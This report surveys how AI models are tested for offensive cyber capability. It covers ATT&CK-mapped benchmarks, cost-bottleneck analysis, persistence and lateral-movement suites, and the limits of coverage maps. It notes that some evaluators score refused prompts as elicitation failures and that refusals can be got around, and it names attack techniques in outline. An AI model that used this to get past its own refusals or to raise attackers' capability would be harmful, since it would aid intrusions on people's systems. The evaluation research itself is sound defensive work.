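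Such a test measures both whether the model will help and whether it can, because the model can refuse. Suppose one model refuses every request about stealing data, and another tries to help but gives useless instructions. Both would look safe under Exfiltration, but someone who found a way around the first model's refusals might get expert help. In 3CB, Anurin and colleagues instead treat a refusal as a failure to bring out what the model can do, and they score each model by its best-performing prompt. A coverage map made from CyberSecEval's prompts therefore should not be merged with one made from 3CB's challenges, even where both have a task in the same cell.

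Meta's third version, which it used for the Llama 3 models in 2024, added tests of whether a model can automate social engineering, help human operators attack on a larger scale, or carry out operations autonomously. These categories are based on how an attacker might use AI rather than on ATT&CK's columns. They also include manipulating people, which 3CB left out.

### Concentrating on costly stages

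Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind were less concerned with filling every column, and argue that the main danger of AI in this field is a sharp fall in the cost of attacks. Few attackers can afford to find an unknown software flaw if it takes an expert months, but more could if a model did it in a day. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a basket of goods, evaluators could track the cost of a basket of typical attacks and check how much AI lowers it at each stage.

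#### From 12,000 cases to seven attack chains

The researchers first collected examples of attacks from three sources: a record of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, compiled by Google's Threat Intelligence Group; a public database of major incidents; and investigations by Mandiant, Google's security company. One of the main datasets covers the use of Gemini by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. It is good evidence of what those groups wanted from AI, but it would miss attackers whom Google had not identified or who used other companies' models.

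Rodriguez and colleagues then selected attacks that are common, do serious damage and would probably benefit from AI. They settled on seven types:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which means flooding a website or network until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker intercepts communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into a web form
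- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has yet reported
- cross-site scripting

#### Finding the bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for the stages that hold attackers up. They drafted a list from Mandiant's data, then surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 famous attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds intrusion. Each expert estimated the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of two attacks, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

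| Kill chain stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The average percentages almost certainly cover all 13 attacks, since they add up to about 100%. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the averages as covering only the attacks in which a given stage was a bottleneck, but that cannot be right for the percentages, because a stage that took at least 10% in each of those attacks could not average 3%.

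With only thirteen attacks, a single one can also change the results a lot. Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%, and its average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. Weaponization's lead looks more solid, since it was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks.

#### Fifty private challenges

For the third step, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 challenges that test the skills needed at these bottlenecks. The challenges came from the unpublished library of Pattern Labs, a testing company since renamed Irregular. Because they are private, a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. Some challenges require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine, some to work without alerting security software, and some to reach a larger goal in a simulated network. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

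Gemini 2.0 Flash's 11 successes were spread unevenly across the skills:

| Skill | Solve rate | Probable count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

Rodriguez and colleagues give only the rates, so the counts in the last column are inferred. If each challenge belongs to one skill, these are the only counts that fit all four rates and the totals of 50 challenges and 11 solutions. There is so little evidence for each rate that one more solution in information gathering would have doubled that skill's rate to 22%.

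If the counts are right, the distribution of challenges in the suite roughly follows the costs. Exploitation and malware development make up 26 of the 50 challenges (52%), while weaponization and exploitation account for 46% of the average cost. These categories have to be compared as pairs because exploit development falls under weaponization in the kill chain. Information gathering makes up 18% of the challenges, close to reconnaissance's 19% share of the cost.

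Rodriguez and colleagues attribute many of the failures to small syntax errors, such as invented command options, and to the model's tendency to try generic strategies or repeat minor variations. They suggest that the model did better at operational security because those challenges depend less on long sequences of perfect commands.

The final step in their plan is a "cost differential score", which would combine measures such as the time a model needs compared with a human. The published results, however, are solve rates, which don't measure how much an attacker would save. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges might save an attacker a lot of money or none, depending on whether those challenges are the expensive ones.

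#### What the list of tested techniques leaves out

Rodriguez and colleagues also publish a map of their tests, which lists 32 representative techniques under the seven stages of the kill chain, eight of them under exploitation. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and man-in-the-middle attacks appear by name. Malware and zero-day attacks are not named, but some entries, such as memory exploitation, could be parts of them. Phishing and denial of service are missing, although both are among the seven attack types in the basket.

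The gap in phishing coverage is partly defensible. The list is only a selection, and the framework tests the stages that are bottlenecks for attackers, so it does not need a complete example of every attack. Researching the victim is a bottleneck in phishing, and the suite does test information gathering. But the entries under delivery are cross-site scripting, man-in-the-middle attacks, exploiting a flaw to gain higher privileges, and changing a system process. None of them involves getting a person to trust a message. Testing that would require simulated people, and 3CB has the same gap.

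The gap is wider for denial of service. Rodriguez and colleagues say the main obstacles to such an attack are generating enough traffic, getting past the defences that filter it, keeping the attack going and staying anonymous. Only staying anonymous has an obvious counterpart in the suite, under operational security. None of the 13 attacks in the expert survey was mainly a denial-of-service attack either. The researchers' heatmap of how far AI could reduce costs still has rows for both phishing and denial of service, but none for cross-site scripting, which they did test. The denial-of-service row in particular must rest mostly on judgement.

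The entries also mix techniques with other things, such as a type of software flaw ("weak randomness") and a type of machine ("domain controller"), so they do not give a clean ATT&CK score. Fourteen different entries have the exact names of ATT&CK techniques, which would be 7% of the 202 techniques that 3CB started from. That happens to equal 3CB's own technique coverage, although one suite aimed for breadth and the other for cost, so readers cannot infer from the percentage how the designers chose their tasks.

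### Tests in 2026

All these model scores are now out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents as of April 2026 make offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier study, also by RAND, people with AI assistance almost never succeeded at the harder challenges.

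Tests also become less informative as models improve. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes existing cyber benchmarks as gradually becoming saturated, meaning that leading models solve so much of them that the scores reveal little about real risk. Irregular also objects that isolated tasks omit the uncertainty of a real campaign and the way its steps depend on each other, and it proposes longer scenarios instead. On a saturated coverage map, a model succeeds in nearly every tested cell. Harder tasks for the same techniques may then be more useful than easy tasks for new ones.

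*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon tested one of its own models with three existing quizzes on security knowledge, the public hacking benchmark Cybench, and expert red teams, who probed the model in realistic environments. On Cybench, Nova 2.0 Lite improved by 7.5% on an earlier model, Nova 1.0 Pro. The mix of tests resembles OCCULT's, with quizzes for breadth and people for depth. But Amazon's automated tests are ready-made benchmarks, so their coverage of ATT&CK depends on what the benchmarks' designers chose to include for other purposes.

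### Choosing between breadth and cost

The argument for concentrating tests on costly stages is that AI can't save an attacker more on a stage than that stage costs. On the survey's averages, a model that did all the installation work for free would cut the cost of an attack by 3%, while one that did all the weaponization would cut it by 36%.

This argument works best for attackers who could already carry out the whole attack. The survey assumed a Google expert of median skill, and a beginner would get stuck at different steps. Installing a backdoor may cost an expert little but be impossible for someone who has never done it, so a model that can handle installation removes a barrier for that person. A developer worried about beginners needs either a second survey or a broader test suite.

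Breadth also protects against wrong guesses about where models are strong. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security, which Rodriguez and colleagues associate mainly with installation and with command and control, the two lowest-cost stages in their survey. A designer who assigned tasks strictly by cost would have written few for those stages and might have missed the model's best results.

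Bottlenecks also change as models improve. Suppose AI cut the cost of weaponization by 90% and changed nothing else. The average attack would then cost about a third less, so reconnaissance would rise from 19% to 28% of the total, and delivery from 8% to 12%, past the 10% threshold. Phishing emails belong to delivery, so a suite that had reasonably left them out would now be missing a test for a bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their attack chains and bottleneck analysis. To catch such shifts, they would need to ask their experts what each stage costs with AI, since the original survey ruled out its use.

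## Mapping existing hacking benchmarks afterwards

Few hacking benchmarks started from ATT&CK, so someone has to map the others to it afterwards to find out what they cover. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, 2025) maps six of them to see how closely they resemble enterprise penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its network and report how they did it.

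### Six benchmarks side by side

Three of the six benchmarks, NYU CTF Bench, AI-Pentest-Benchmark and 3CB, mostly set separate exercises on single machines. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from past CSAW hacking competitions, and 3CB has 15 small challenges. The other three, AutoAttacker's test network, Game of Active Directory (GoAD) and MHBench, use connected machines. GoAD is a practice Windows network, and MHBench has ten environments of 25 to 50 machines each.

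For five of the benchmarks, Missotten and colleagues used the lists of ATT&CK techniques, tactics or related concepts that the benchmarks' creators had already published. MHBench's creators had released neither labels nor source code, so Missotten and colleagues mapped it themselves from the descriptions in its paper. They then calculated the share of each benchmark's tasks that falls under each of the 14 tactics ATT&CK had at the time, which doesn't measure how much of ATT&CK the benchmark covers.

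Missotten and colleagues also grouped some of the tactics to compare early and late stages. "Initial compromise" consists of Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access. "Post-compromise" consists of Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Collection, which all require the attacker to be inside already. The other seven tactics are in neither group because they can begin around the time of the break-in and recur later.

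| Benchmark | Initial compromise | Post-compromise | Neither group | Lateral Movement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 16% | 0% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7% | 25% | 68% | 0% |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 54% | 7% |
| GoAD | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 44% | 6% |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 41% | 11% |

Missotten and colleagues conclude that benchmarks underrepresent post-compromise tactics relative to their importance in real operations, but the table alone doesn't show this. A benchmark with its tasks spread evenly over the 14 tactics would have 21% under initial compromise and 29% under post-compromise. 3CB and MHBench have more than 29% under post-compromise, and AutoAttacker and NYU CTF Bench come close. Four of the six benchmarks have less than 21% under initial compromise, and only AI-Pentest-Benchmark clearly concentrates on it.

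### Behind the percentages

NYU CTF Bench has no challenges under Lateral Movement because each challenge consists of standalone software, such as a program to reverse-engineer, an encrypted file or a web server with a login page. There is no second machine to move to, so adding another 200 challenges of the same kind would still leave the cell empty.

The benchmark's 11% under Persistence is more surprising, since a player has no reason to stay on a machine after finding the flag. Missotten and colleagues suspect that the figure reflects how someone categorised the challenges, and that few of them test persistence as an intruder in a company network would practise it. A more detailed table in *CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi et al., 2025), which lists how many NYU challenges involve each of 45 ATT&CK techniques, supports this suspicion. If each technique is counted under every tactic that ATT&CK assigned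 to it at the time, the resulting percentages match the NYU row to within a percentage point, and 24 of the 30 labels under Persistence are for one technique, Hijack Execution Flow.

In ATT&CK, this technique means getting the operating system to run the attacker's code in place of a legitimate program, for example by putting a malicious file where the system looks first. The code can then run again whenever the program starts. The NYU challenges probably test something else. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao et al., 2025) describes one in which the player overflows a memory buffer to make a running program jump to the function that prints the flag. This literally hijacks the program's execution, but it does not give the player a way back in later.

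The label also counts three times in the row, because ATT&CK listed the technique under Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. Without the label, NYU CTF Bench's post-compromise share would fall from 25% to 11%.

GoAD's tasks are 40% Credential Access, 40% Discovery, 10% Reconnaissance and 10% Lateral Movement. Most of this is work an intruder does inside a Windows network, looking for accounts and passwords, and Missotten and colleagues say GoAD supports a focused evaluation of post-exploitation tactics. Yet their grouping puts Credential Access and Discovery, 80% of the tasks, in neither category. If these counted as post-compromise, GoAD's post-compromise share would rise from 10% to 90%, and MHBench's from 42% to 70%. AI-Pentest-Benchmark's would still be only 22%.

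Relying on creators' labels also means repeating their mistakes. 3CB's row has 0% under Resource Development and 13% under Defense Evasion, which matches the apparent labelling error in 3CB's table of challenges. Moving the program-signing challenge to Resource Development would raise the benchmark's initial-compromise share from 13% to 20%, because each of its 15 challenges accounts for nearly 7 percentage points.

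### How much testing the later stages deserve

The claim that benchmarks underrepresent lateral movement rests mainly on one figure. Missotten and colleagues write that attackers spend roughly 80% of their time on lateral movement, while no benchmark in the table has more than 11% there. Their source for the 80% is a 2016 white paper by the company Smokescreen Technologies, and they note that its link no longer works. Readers therefore can't easily check whose attacks the company studied or how it measured the time. The white paper's subtitle, "The red team edition", suggests that it may describe hired testers more than criminals.

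The number has also changed meaning as it spread. Senseon's *MITRE ATT&CK Lateral Movement Techniques*, a security company's blog post, says that lateral movement makes up about 80% of a typical attack chain, not 80% of its time, and that it happens in about 60% of attacks. Even if those attacks spent 80% of their time on lateral movement, the average across all attacks would be 48%, assuming they last equally long.

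Missotten and colleagues offer two other statistics, both from the security company Mandiant. In 2023, attackers exploited flaws an average of five days after the software fix was released, which doesn't measure how long anyone worked on the break-in. In 2024, intruders remained undetected for a median of 11 days, including any time they were idle. That median was 205 days in 2014, so a white paper from 2016 probably describes much longer intrusions than today's.

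By contrast, Rodriguez and colleagues' survey of Google's security experts attributes 27% of the average cost to everything after exploitation, including lateral movement, which is less than it attributes to weaponization alone. Both sources could be right, because the survey includes the cost of preparing an attack and the white paper apparently covers only time spent on the operation. An evaluator who used the survey to decide how many tasks to write for each stage would produce a very different suite from one who used the white paper.

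The benchmarks' low coverage of later stages is a better reason to test them more, and it doesn't depend on the 80% figure. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Command and Control has a share of 1.7%, Impact 2.3%, Exfiltration 2.5% and Collection 3%, while an even split would give each tactic about 7%. Yet stealing data or doing damage is often the point of an intrusion. Only Resource Development, which is part of preparing an attack, has a lower average, at 1%. Lateral Movement has a higher share, at 5.7%. These averages give GoAD as much weight as the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, so they are only a rough guide.

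The share of tasks in each category does not show how many techniques the benchmarks miss. For example, 47% of AI-Pentest-Benchmark's tasks fall under Reconnaissance, but they might all scan a machine in the same way or in ten different ways.

Missotten and colleagues don't recommend uniform coverage. They caution that a benchmark with adequate coverage may still be ineffective because individual tasks can be too simple or unrealistic, and that their map doesn't show how tasks depend on each other. They think a test of persistence should also give the model a realistic chance to move on and pursue a goal. They still consider some form of mapping the minimum requirement for comparing benchmarks, and they want developers to publish a standard description of each test environment.

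### Success rates by technique

The table in Shao and colleagues' paper also gives results for each technique, which Missotten and colleagues' map does not. It compares three agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands and react to the output. D-CIPHER, by Udeshi and colleagues, divides each challenge between a planner and several executors. Shao and colleagues built CRAKEN on D-CIPHER and added a searchable library with 1,298 write-ups of challenges from other competitions. EnIGMA is an earlier agent with interactive tools. The results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

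| Technique | Challenges | CRAKEN solved | D-CIPHER solved | EnIGMA solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation for Client Execution | 36 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Hijack Execution Flow | 24 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | 17 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsecured Credentials | 16 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Brute Force | 11 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Exploitation for Credential Access | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
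| All 45 techniques (total labels) | 211 | 34 | 27 | 26 |
| Different techniques solved at least once | 45 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

Shao and colleagues say that CRAKEN solves 25–30% more techniques than earlier agents, but this figure compares total labels, of which CRAKEN has 34 and the earlier agents have 27 and 26. CRAKEN solved the same 15 distinct techniques as D-CIPHER and one more than EnIGMA. It got better at techniques the other agents could already solve, which isn't an increase in breadth.

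The benchmark covers 45 of the 202 techniques in version 15.1 of ATT&CK, or 22%, which is three times 3CB's figure. However, 22 of the 45 appear in only one challenge each, and requiring at least two challenges per technique would cut coverage to 11%. CRAKEN solved no challenges for 30 of the techniques, but 21 of those had only one challenge. Because CRAKEN solves only about one challenge in five, failing a single challenge is weak evidence that it can't perform the technique.

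Some challenges seem to have no technique. The best version of CRAKEN solved 44 challenges (22% of the benchmark), but the table lists only 30 labels for it, so at least 14 of the solved challenges must be unlabelled. More than half of NYU CTF Bench is cryptography (53 challenges) or reverse engineering (51 challenges), which means working out what a program does without its source code. ATT&CK has few entries for either, because it describes what intruders do to their victims. The missing labels can even reverse a comparison, as this version of CRAKEN solved two more challenges than the standard one but has four fewer labels.

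### A benchmark for electricity substations

*CritBench* maps its 81 substation tasks onto eight techniques in ATT&CK's industrial matrix, under the tactics Discovery, Collection, Evasion and Impact. If the labels are right, the tasks cover 10% of the 78 techniques and a third of the 12 tactics in the current version.

Of the 81 tasks, 30 have the model read configuration files, 30 have it analyse recorded network traffic, and 21 let it interact with a running simulation of substation equipment. The impressive-sounding techniques, those listed under Evasion and Impact, all depend on the 21 simulation tasks. These techniques include Manipulation of Control, where the model opens circuit breakers, and Loss of Protection, where it changes the current limits at which a protective relay reacts. The mapping doesn't list the number of tasks for each technique, so nobody can use it to calculate each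 technique's share of the tasks or tell which techniques were tested only once.

At least one label is doubtful. *CritBench* classifies auditing configuration files as Project File Infection, which means planting malicious code in such files. A model that can list the protective devices in a file has some of the knowledge needed to tamper with the file, but it has not done so.

The results are broken down by type of task and not by technique. Models reached higher scores when they could use a set of ready-made functions for the substation's communication protocols:

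| Type of task | GPT-5.1 without the functions | GPT-5.1 with them | Qwen3.5 without | Qwen3.5 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 95.7% | 94.7% | 80.5% | 96.9% |
| Recorded traffic | 85.0% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Live equipment | 60.1% | 98.1% | 25.5% | 82.4% |

The functions made little difference to how well GPT-5.1 read files, but they raised its score on live equipment by 38 percentage points and Qwen3.5's by 57. A map based on the runs without the functions would have shown Qwen3.5 as weak in the tasks that could cause a blackout. An attacker could write similar functions once and reuse them, so the higher scores are probably the better guide to risk.

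### Whether the gaps have narrowed in 2026

Missotten and colleagues found persistence missing from three of their six benchmarks, but a newer benchmark now tests it specifically. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 203 tasks that start with limited access to a machine someone has already broken into. The model has to set up a way to keep that access. The test software then cancels the original credentials, restarts services or reboots the machine, and checks whether the method still works and has not damaged the machine's normal functions.

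The tasks cover 46 kinds of mechanism, such as scheduled jobs and system services. The scoring shows where attempts fail. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid file or script in 74.9% of tasks and got the system to accept it in 56.2%. It completed 42.4% of tasks in full, counting the best of three attempts. On 128 tasks with security controls switched on, the five models tested scored between 5.5% and 13.3%.

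Chen and colleagues' highest score, 44.8%, is for the same model in OpenAI's Codex software. It excludes 22 tasks because Codex's safety rules blocked all three attempts at each. Counting those tasks as failures would lower the score to 39.9%, below the model's result in the standard setup. The 44.8% figure is closer to what the model can do, while 39.9% is closer to what a Codex user would get from it.

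Tests of lateral movement have multiplied as well. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) already included simulated networks that require it. But when *AEGIS* (2026) reviewed tests of hacking agents in January, it identified only one multi-machine benchmark, MHBench, which was not public at the time. By June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had introduced eight networks containing 156 internal machines. In August, *RangeFactory* (2026) followed with 1,148 networks in which the model has to break into three machines one after another. These networks cover 287 different attack chains, with four versions of each, so they are less varied than the total suggests.

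Some new benchmarks with ATT&CK labels don't fill gaps in attack testing. *SecRespond* (2026) covers 21 techniques in ten simulated intrusions, but it tests models as defenders investigating those intrusions. Recognising a stolen password in the evidence doesn't demonstrate the ability to steal one, so these techniques belong on a separate map from those covered by attack tests.

Research attention seems to have shifted less than these examples suggest. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) includes a table on penetration testing that lists reconnaissance at 17% and lateral movement at 2%, apparently as shares of the papers reviewed. Complete penetration tests, some of which probably include lateral movement, account for another 14%. The new benchmarks have narrowed the gaps in Persistence and Lateral Movement. There is less sign of progress on Command and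 Control, Collection and Exfiltration, which had even smaller average shares in the six older benchmarks.

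## What a marked technique proves

Newer benchmarks mark cells that older ones left blank, but a mark can rest on a single easy task. The best evidence on how much a mark proves comes from security products, which companies scored by ATT&CK coverage before anyone tested AI models this way. Endpoint detection products monitor a company's computers and raise an alarm when activity matches a rule. Rule writers usually label each rule with the ATT&CK technique it should catch, and a map of these labels shows which techniques the product covers.

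Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* whether such coverage is a sound measure of security, as many buyers assume. In a 2020 survey cited in the paper, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate their products, and a risk assessment company told the researchers that some of its customers take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

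### Coverage of three commercial products

Virkud and colleagues collected the rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as of October 2022 and compared their labels with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK. They counted a technique as covered if at least one rule was labelled with it. Carbon Black covered 105 techniques, Splunk 100 and Elastic 92, which is between 48% and 55% of the total, although each product covered at least 13 of the 14 tactics. Sigma, a free collection with hundreds of contributors, covered 79% of the techniques.

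A technique with one rule counts the same on the map as a technique with many. Carbon Black had 142 rules for System Binary Proxy Execution, in which an intruder gets a trusted program to run malicious code, while some techniques had only one.

Vendors also score their rules so that analysts know which alarms to investigate first. Severity is the damage an attack could do, confidence is the likelihood that an alarm is genuine, and risk combines the two. Not every vendor publishes every score. Virkud and colleagues recalculated coverage without the lower-scoring rules:

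| Rules counted | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Medium risk or higher | no score | 43% | 42% |
| High risk or higher | no score | 25% | 26% |
| High severity or higher | 46% | no score | 26% |
| High confidence or higher | no score | 46% | no score |

Counting only high-risk rules halves the coverage of Splunk and Elastic. Virkud and colleagues conclude that rules of little practical value inflate the totals. Unreliable alarms probably explain only a small part of Splunk's drop, since its high-confidence rules alone still cover 46% of techniques. The rest of the drop may come from excluding rules for activity that Splunk considers less damaging but that a customer might still want to know about. Scores also vary widely among rules for the same technique, so an analyst can't judge how serious an alarm is from the technique's name.

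None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques (27.7%). A company that bought all three would therefore have covered only 72%. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of the missing techniques and identified likely reasons for 51 of them, which fall into three main groups:

- The known ways of detecting the technique work badly, often because they would cause too many false alarms.
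- The attack takes place on systems that the product doesn't monitor, such as cloud servers or social media.
- Detection requires knowledge of the customer's own software and settings.

The vendors did not confirm these reasons, but MITRE describes the suggested detection methods as ineffective for 14 of the techniques. Adding rules for those techniques would raise a product's coverage but could make the product worse by giving analysts more false alarms to sort through.

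### One threat, different labels

Virkud and colleagues also looked at 37 threats, such as malicious programs, software flaws and hacking groups, that at least two of the products mention in their rules. For 19 of the threats, no two products shared any technique labels. The labels matched perfectly for only one threat. The three products together associated the criminal group FIN7 with 14 techniques, and no two agreed on any of them.

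These figures exaggerate the disagreement over labels, because a group like FIN7 does many things and each vendor may have written rules for different parts of its attacks. A fairer test is to compare rules that detect the same activity. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule for nslookup, a standard program that finds the network address for a website's name. Intruders can hide messages in these lookups. Both rules raise an alarm when someone runs nslookup with certain options, and they differ only in that Splunk's list has one more option.

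Elastic labels its rule Application Layer Protocol, under the tactic Command and Control, while Splunk labels its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under Exfiltration. In their slides on the study, Virkud and colleagues give the example of a simple lookup of usenix.org, which would set off both rules. An analyst using Elastic would suspect that someone was controlling the machine, while one using Splunk would suspect data theft. Either could be right, because the command alone doesn't show what the hidden messages are for.

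A MITRE employee told Virkud and colleagues that such inconsistency might not be a problem and that the diversity could even be good. They accept this for experienced analysts, who use the labels to help explain an alarm. But they object to counting the labels, because the same rule could raise a product's coverage of either tactic.

Labellers who work from the same instructions agree more often. In *CTI2TTP*, the labellers of attack reports reached a kappa of 0.76, somewhat above the 0.67 and 0.68 in the studies by Das and Ryan and their colleagues. *CTI2TTP* also lists the most common causes of the remaining disputes. Sometimes a sentence strongly implied a technique without naming it, and the labellers disagreed on whether that was enough to label it. In other cases the text showed the attacker's purpose but not the method, and one labeller chose the most likely technique while the other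 left it blank. Hacking tasks raise the same questions, so an evaluator should settle both in writing before labelling starts.

Agreement can be much lower with less preparation. *AnnoCTR* (2024) compared the techniques that two people found in each of nine threat reports, and their lists matched at an average F1 of 54%. At that rate, two lists of ten techniques would have five or six in common. The second person had trained on a similar task in another field and had not worked on the first phase of labelling, which may have lowered the agreement.

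Language models disagree over labels too. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used several models to map recordings of network attacks to ATT&CK. In one dataset, 34 votes split two to two, mainly because its labels describe whole attack campaigns rather than individual actions. The 23 split votes in two other datasets typically involved techniques that look alike on a network, such as Application Layer Protocol and Exfiltration Over C2 Channel when both use ordinary web traffic. The study dropped 12 techniques, 17.6% of its starting list, because the models could not agree whether a recording covered them indirectly or not at all. Dropping them keeps doubtful marks off the map but also reduces the number of techniques against which coverage is calculated.

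### One technique, different procedures

Rule labels only show what a vendor intended to detect. MITRE's product evaluations come closer to measuring what products detect. MITRE imitates known hacking groups on a prepared network and records what each product detects at every step. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed the four rounds from 2018 to 2022, in which 37 vendors took part.

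Shen and colleagues found that every product recorded Archive Collected Data, which means compressing or encrypting files before stealing them, in the 2020 round, but only one of 30 did in the 2022 round. Average visibility across techniques was about 80% in both rounds, so the products had not become worse in general. They conclude that the technique is too coarse a unit for measuring coverage, because attackers can carry out the same technique in completely different ways. Archive Collected Data is an extreme case, but smaller differences appear even within one product. AhnLab's software raised alarms about some of the files that an attacker downloaded with PowerShell, a Windows command tool, but missed other PowerShell downloads from the same address.

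Grouping steps can also improve a score in the evaluations. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of the 2020 round. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones, of which CrowdStrike's product missed 22. It raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 it recorded. A step can count as detected if the product detects any part of it, just as a technique can count as covered if one rule or task addresses some version of it.

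Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* adds that some of the techniques MITRE tracks and tests can be completely harmless. For example, opening a Unix shell, the standard command line on Linux machines, has its own sub-technique number, although administrators do it routinely. A product that raised an alarm every time would get full marks for that entry but annoy its users.

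Like Strom and colleagues, MITRE's *Get Started* warns against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, and tells companies not to "shout 'Bingo'" when they have one technique. MITRE's newest advice, *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), goes further and proposes a different unit, the implementation. This is a distinct way of carrying out a technique, described by the steps it takes and the parts of the system it touches. It is narrower than a technique but broader than a procedure, which can include details as specific as one group's choice of tool.

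Feffer's example is an intruder who sets up a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at a chosen time. The intruder can use PowerShell, run a program called schtasks.exe, supply a definition file or edit the Windows Registry. The result may be the same, but each method leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, Feffer would report coverage of 2/8 instead of colouring the cell green. She adds separate scores for how hard a rule is to evade and how well it distinguishes attacks from normal activity. MITRE built its list of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of test scripts, so the list could miss a ninth method, which would make 2/8 too favourable.

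### Reading the marks in AI tests

An exercise in a hacking suite usually tests one implementation of a technique, or lets the model choose one. Suppose a model creates a scheduled task with schtasks.exe. The map then has a mark for Scheduled Task, but the result shows only that the model can create a scheduled task that way, on that system. A failure proves even less, because the model might have succeeded with another method.

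If, for example, a technique has eight implementations and a model has an independent 10% chance of being able to carry out each, there is a 57% chance that it can carry out at least one. A suite that tests just one of them would record a failure 90% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a model that is bad at one method is probably bad at similar ones, so the gap would be smaller. Requiring several tasks per technique helps only if the tasks use different implementations. In tests of attacks on AI systems, even rewording an attack can change the outcome.

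Easy and hard tasks can also mark the same entry. Nearly every hacking task in a Linux terminal exercises the Unix Shell sub-technique, even if the model only lists files. In Chen and colleagues' tests of persistence, models scored much lower on tasks with security controls on, but tasks with and without those controls could have the same ATT&CK label. A useful map would therefore record the conditions of each task, including whether defences were active.

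Using sub-techniques instead of techniques reduces the variety within each cell but makes labelling harder. Lupinacci and colleagues explain that a longer series of commands often gives enough context to identify the technique, while telling related sub-techniques apart requires more specific clues. Even a sub-technique can be too broad, as with Scheduled Task in ATT&CK. For an important cell, listing the implementations that the tasks require may be more practical.

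#### Where the comparison with products fails

A technique can be easy to perform but hard to detect, or the reverse. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) describes a group of "ambiguous" techniques, whose visible traces are not enough to show whether someone means harm. An intruder's ping, for example, looks like an administrator's, but any model that can use a terminal can send one. False alarms explain many of the gaps in product coverage, but they are no reason to leave a technique out of an AI test, because the model being tested doesn't have to work out anyone's intentions.

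If a technique can be carried out in eight ways, a company that detects two of them is still exposed to the other six, but an attacker using a model that can perform two may not need the rest, because one working method is often enough. A solved task is therefore better evidence that a model could be dangerous than a single detection rule is that a company is safe. The weakness of product coverage applies mainly to failed tasks, because showing that a model can't perform a technique would require testing every promising way of doing it.

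Virkud and colleagues read rule labels and did not run attacks against the products, whereas an AI evaluator sees whether the model succeeded. Their coverage of 48–55% is therefore comparable to the coverage of a test suite before anyone has run it, not to the share of techniques that a model has mastered. Their percentages also don't predict how often AI evaluators will disagree about labels, because a hacking task usually has a reference solution and a detection rule does not.

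### Techniques that resist testing

The 53 techniques that no product covered are a useful place to start when asking which ones a sandbox (a closed test environment) could include. The counts and examples below are from Virkud and colleagues. The judgement in the last column applies only to the example.

| Likely reason for having no rule | Techniques | Example | Could a sandbox test a model on it? |
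|---|---|---|---|
| Detection works badly | 21 | Search Victim-Owned Websites | Yes, with an invented company's website |
| Targets systems other than the monitored computers | 13 | Compromise Infrastructure | Yes, but someone has to build the outside servers |
| Depends on the customer's software | 9 | Steal Application Access Token | Yes, with one suitable application |
| Takes place on other organisations' platforms | 8 | Gather Victim Org Information | Partly, with imitation social media |
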